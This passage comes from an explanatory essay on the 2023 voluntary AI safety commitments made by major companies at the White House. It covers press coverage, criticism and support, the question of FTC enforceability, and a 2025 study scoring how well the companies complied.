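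Membership was open to companies that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety and were willing to contribute. The founders defined frontier models much as the scope clause did, as models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that definition would exclude a company whose best model only matched the most advanced ones. Amazon, Inflection and Meta were not founding members.

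In the Fortune report *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...*, Confino (2023) described the forum as possibly the first true AI lobby. The founders said they would work with policymakers, but most of the activities they listed were technical. A body that writes the industry's safety standards could still influence the law, since legislators often borrow existing standards.

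### What changed later

Mustafa Suleyman and his cofounder Karén Simonyan left Inflection for Microsoft in March 2024. Because the pledges applied to companies rather than individuals, Inflection's new management inherited them less than a year after Suleyman had stood beside Biden.

In March 2025, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the pledges from a page once titled "Tracking Voluntary Commitments". According to People of Color in Tech, Anthropic's Jack Clark replied that the removal "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix.

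The pledges were back on Anthropic's page by August 28, 2025, listed fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments. In the rest of the page, Anthropic linked its safety practices to other agreements, mainly an international code of conduct from the G7 and commitments made at a summit in Seoul, but never to the 2023 pledges. The same was true of the July 2026 version.

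## How did the press, politicians and outside groups respond?

Most people who commented welcomed the pledges as a start and said laws should follow. They disagreed mainly about how much voluntary pledges were worth in the meantime.

### News coverage

O'Brien and Miller (2023) opened their Associated Press story, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, with the companies' agreement to meet safeguards "brokered" by the administration. Their second paragraph noted that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The New York Times story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser called the safeguards "only an early, tentative step". The Washington Post treated the announcement as an escalation of the administration's role in the debate over regulation.

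Bloomberg Government led with Biden's warning about the threats from AI. It noted that companies had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them, and that they could release products without an outside group's approval. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* led with the promise of safe and transparent products, but Axios found no benchmarks for judging whether companies had kept that promise. The White House could not give Axios a timeline for progress checks.

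Two news agencies led with watermarking. Agence France-Presse wrote of watermarks on "fabricated images" (*Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations*, The Star, 2023). Reuters wrongly wrote that the companies would watermark "all forms of content", including text (*OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety*, Arab News, 2023), but the pledge covers only sound and images.

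The Post and Axios also reported that the labels would cover text. So did DW's *AI* (2023), which the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle compiled from agency stories, although it also quoted a White House official who said the measure "applies to audio and visual content". The fact sheet probably caused the mistake, because it referred only to "content". Readers might well have expected labels on ChatGPT's writing, which the companies had not promised. Ee and O'Brien warned that disinformation campaigns using AI-written text could remain a concern.

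None of the stories from the Associated Press, the Times, the Post, Reuters, Bloomberg or Axios mentioned the scope clause. By Monday, July 24, CNAS and Senator Mark Warner had pointed out that the pledges mostly concerned the most advanced models.

### "Not enforceable"

The most common objection was that the pledges were voluntary, and it came from people who otherwise liked them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) said it appreciated the administration's efforts but that voluntary commitments were "not enough when it comes to Big Tech". It wanted Congress and regulators to set enforceable rules.

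James Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, gave the day's most widely used quotation. The Associated Press, the Post and Deutsche Welle all quoted him as saying that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. His full statement, in Common Sense Media's *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023), began by commending the White House. He based his doubts on the behavior of social media companies, which he said had offered "lip service" and then put profits first.

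The Times similarly quoted only the criticism from Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, who said the pledges were "not enforceable" and that Congress should promptly pass a law. In VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, Barrett also called them "an important first step" because companies would test models before release instead of waiting for problems to appear in public.

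Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the administration would "use every lever that we have in the federal government to enforce these commitments". NPR noted that there was no exact outline of how it would do so. Zients also said legislation was needed, which suggests he knew the government's existing powers were weak.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce them?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was the most plausible enforcer of the commitments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine briefly raised the possibility of FTC enforcement. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), from the law firm Kelley Drye, made the case at more length, arguing that a broken promise can count as deception even if no law required the promise and the company made it in a blog post or at a public event.

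The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programs for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. It had also challenged companies that claimed to follow the advertising industry's own codes. The FTC judges a promise by its "net impression" on an ordinary consumer, so careful wording does not always protect a company. State authorities have almost identical powers.

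Kelley Drye conceded that many pledges were vague, but thought the promises to test systems and report their limits were "actionable now". That seems too strong, because the scope clause postponed both duties until a company released a model beyond the 2023 frontier. The FTC could perhaps answer that consumers never heard about the clause. That argument would work better against Google, which illustrated its announcement with existing products, than against Amazon, which explained the clause, or OpenAI, which reprinted it. Biden described the commitments more broadly, but this would not help the FTC much, since the companies did not write his speech. Most of the FTC's privacy cases have ended in settlements, so courts have had few chances to rule on its approach.

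FTC officials showed some interest in this kind of enforcement. In September 2023 Samuel Levine, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, said that self-regulation was not enough for AI and that the FTC would keep challenging deceptive practices, according to Hunton's *FTC Bureau Director Outlines FTC's Proactive Approach to AI Regulation*. In January 2024 the agency told AI companies to keep their privacy promises, wherever they had made them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Need A Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance?* (2024).

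The FTC had become less eager to regulate AI by January 2026. Levine's successor, Chris Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). The FTC can bring a deception case without a new rule, but it does not seem to have brought one over the 2023 pledges.

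### "Nothing new"

The Times story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser was the harshest of the main news reports. It said the rules were "largely the lowest common denominator" and that each company could interpret them differently. As an example, it said the companies had promised strict security for model weights without specifying what that meant, and that such security was already in their commercial interest. Experts told the Times that the companies were already doing what they had promised.

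The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had already brought in outsiders to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it widely, and that Google had already said it was developing watermarks. But a senior White House official told the Post that the pledges would raise standards and would be "pushing the envelope." Officials had also claimed that some companies would have to change, but FedScoop's account does not name any.

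Both sides could be right, because a common minimum standard changes little for the most careful company and more for the others. Tim Fist wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023) that the seven companies included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build frontier models, so even a modest minimum would apply to nearly all the companies that mattered. A New York Times column excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* argued that getting "bitter rivals" to agree to anything was a step forward.

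### "A substitute for law"

Axios warned that the pledges could become a reason to "slow-walk" tougher legislation, and compared the White House's approach to the Obama administration's light touch with social media companies a decade earlier. The pledges fell far short of several bills then before Congress, including one on AI and biological weapons and the No Robot Bosses Act, which dealt with AI in the workplace.

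A White House official told the Post that the pledges "do not change the need for legislative action", including a privacy law. Another told reporters that the administration was in touch with Congress about that need. The Times wrote that the companies were partly trying to "forestall, or shape" regulation, but that the agreement was unlikely to slow it.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the White House might have turned to the companies because a divided Congress limited what it could do. "They want to look like they're doing something," she said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023). She argued that a government should regulate companies instead of compromising with them.

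Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, was more favorable. He called the pledges "a good place to start" and said they would at best buy time to agree on which rules needed the force of law, according to Cohen's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech; Experts Are Unimpressed*. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law more than three years later. The pledges are probably not to blame, since the Times had described members as "far from agreement" on the day of the announcement.

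### "Too narrow"

Senator Warner, a Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, pursued this objection the furthest. On July 21 he called the pledges "a step in the right direction" but said that "some degree of regulation" was also necessary, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* (2023). Three days later he wrote to Biden. The letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023), asked the administration to:

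- extend all the pledges to less capable models, whose wider use could make them the most frequent source of misuse;
- obtain commitments to prevent specific abuses, such as sexual images made without a person's consent, social scoring, some real-time facial recognition, and help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons;
- work more closely with companies on national security threats.

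The third request came from conversations with AI companies, which had said privately that they would not know how best to report a suspected break-in or a foreign government's attempt to write malware with their tools. This was a practical gap in the pledge on sharing information.

On August 16, Warner wrote to the seven companies, asking them to broaden their pledges. He also wrote to Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI, asking what they planned to do about security and transparency. *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2023) describes the letters.

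Apple, Scale AI and Stability AI later joined the pledges, but the other three did not. It is unclear whether Warner's letters made a difference, because the White House was already expecting more companies to join. He got part of his second request in 2024, when the White House secured the separate commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images that Wang and colleagues describe.

Warner also wanted companies to make similar promises before releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the seven companies had not agreed on this, since Meta published some of its most advanced models while most of the others were more reluctant to do so. Supporters of open release say it lets more people find flaws and hold developers accountable, while opponents fear misuse. Fist thought open release of frontier models would make many of the other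 pledges "much less valuable".

Fist also gave the best reason for limiting the pledges to frontier models. He argued that so many companies could build narrower systems that getting a voluntary promise from each would be nearly impossible, though he thought regulating those systems was important too.

Other critics pointed to subjects the pledges left out. Axios listed transparency about training data, payment for copyright holders, and the effect of AI on jobs. The Washington Times (2023) noted that the pledges did nothing about developers in Russia or China. Bender, by contrast, thought the pledges put too much emphasis on speculative dangers. She said the passage on models copying themselves "doesn't sound like grounded thinking about actual risks". The list containing that passage also includes testing for bias and discrimination.

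### "Good for the incumbents"

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that companies with a financial stake in AI should be part of the conversation but "should not be leading" it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, said established firms could "game" such agreements while newcomers had no say. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help write "the test by which they will be graded".

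The White House had met with civil rights and union leaders, but only company representatives stood beside Biden on July 21. The pledges could hardly have hurt start-ups, which were free not to join, but a later law based on them might, because newcomers would have to follow rules that their largest competitors had helped to write.

Two commentators on the political right disagreed about who had pressured whom. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Microsoft was "calling the shots" and that the pledges were "toothless". The Daily Caller story also mentioned that Microsoft's chief technology officer had hosted a fundraiser for Biden in June. Charles Sauer of the Market Institute, by contrast, saw "the government strong-arming these companies" and wanted a "separation of tech and state". Neither offered evidence from the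 negotiations.

### Supporters

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the pledges most warmly. Its Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar argued that governments could create and revise "soft law" (rules without legal force) much faster than legislation, which mattered because AI was changing quickly. In *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right* (2023), they also urged Biden to persuade the European Union to copy this approach and avoid "heavy-handed" rules such as its proposed AI Act. Most other supporters wanted the pledges to lead to binding rules.

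BSA (2023), a trade association for business software companies, said the announcement could supply "some of the architecture for regulatory guardrails". It wanted Congress to pass a law and had its own proposals for high-risk systems that might discriminate.

Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, "applauded" the administration but called the pledges "no substitute" for executive and legislative action. Its *Statement on Big Tech Companies' Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023) asked for immediate steps before the 2024 elections, including a ruling that deceptive AI advertisements break existing campaign law.

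Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, gave the companies "some credit" for reasonably detailed statements of intent. Six days after Tech Brew published her criticism, Nonnecke (2023) also made a favorable case in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*. She granted that it was easy to call the pledges "too weak, too vague, and too late".

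### Congress and other governments

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, praised the pledges and said he would build on them with the administration and "our bipartisan colleagues", according to O'Brien and Miller. He was already preparing his own AI legislation. The main news stories quoted no Republican member of Congress and no foreign government, although the White House had consulted 20 governments.

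Michael Depp of CNAS found it "conspicuous" that, after those conversations, other countries had not issued similar commitments. Wang and colleagues list several that followed: a Canadian voluntary code and a G7 code of conduct later in 2023, and safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from several countries joined the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and all seven companies from the White House event.

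### Could anyone measure compliance?

Axios had complained that there was no standard for measuring compliance, and Fist wanted companies to have a way to prove they had kept their promises. In 2025 Wang and colleagues created a standard made up of 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered these using only what the companies had published about themselves, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers each scored every company on every question, making 480 judgments apiece. They initially disagreed on 117, about a quarter, and settled these with the rest of the team. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the pledges.

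The original seven companies averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspected that the original seven scored higher because their business practices fit the pledges better, though those companies also had slightly more time to publish evidence.

| Pledge | Average score, 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% |
| Public reports | 64% |
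| Research on social risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The score for watermarking is high partly because the researchers gave full marks to the half of the companies that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The other eight averaged 84%, which was still the best result for any pledge.

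The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another. Either average is the lowest for any of the eight commitments. Companies have good reason to keep security arrangements private, but not rewards for reporting problems, which attract few reports if nobody knows about them. Eight companies still scored zero on rewards.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only two companies whose red-teaming covered every risk listed in the pledge.

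Some questions were almost impossible to answer fairly. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Because of such cases, the researchers questioned whether commitments this general were "meaningful".

The scores have other limits. The researchers tested each company's leading model at the end of 2024 without first establishing that the scope clause covered it, so some companies may have lost points for not doing things they had never promised. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed the companies' behavior, because it does not compare what they did with what they would have done without the pledges. A company that had always tested its models would score as well as one that started because of the White House.
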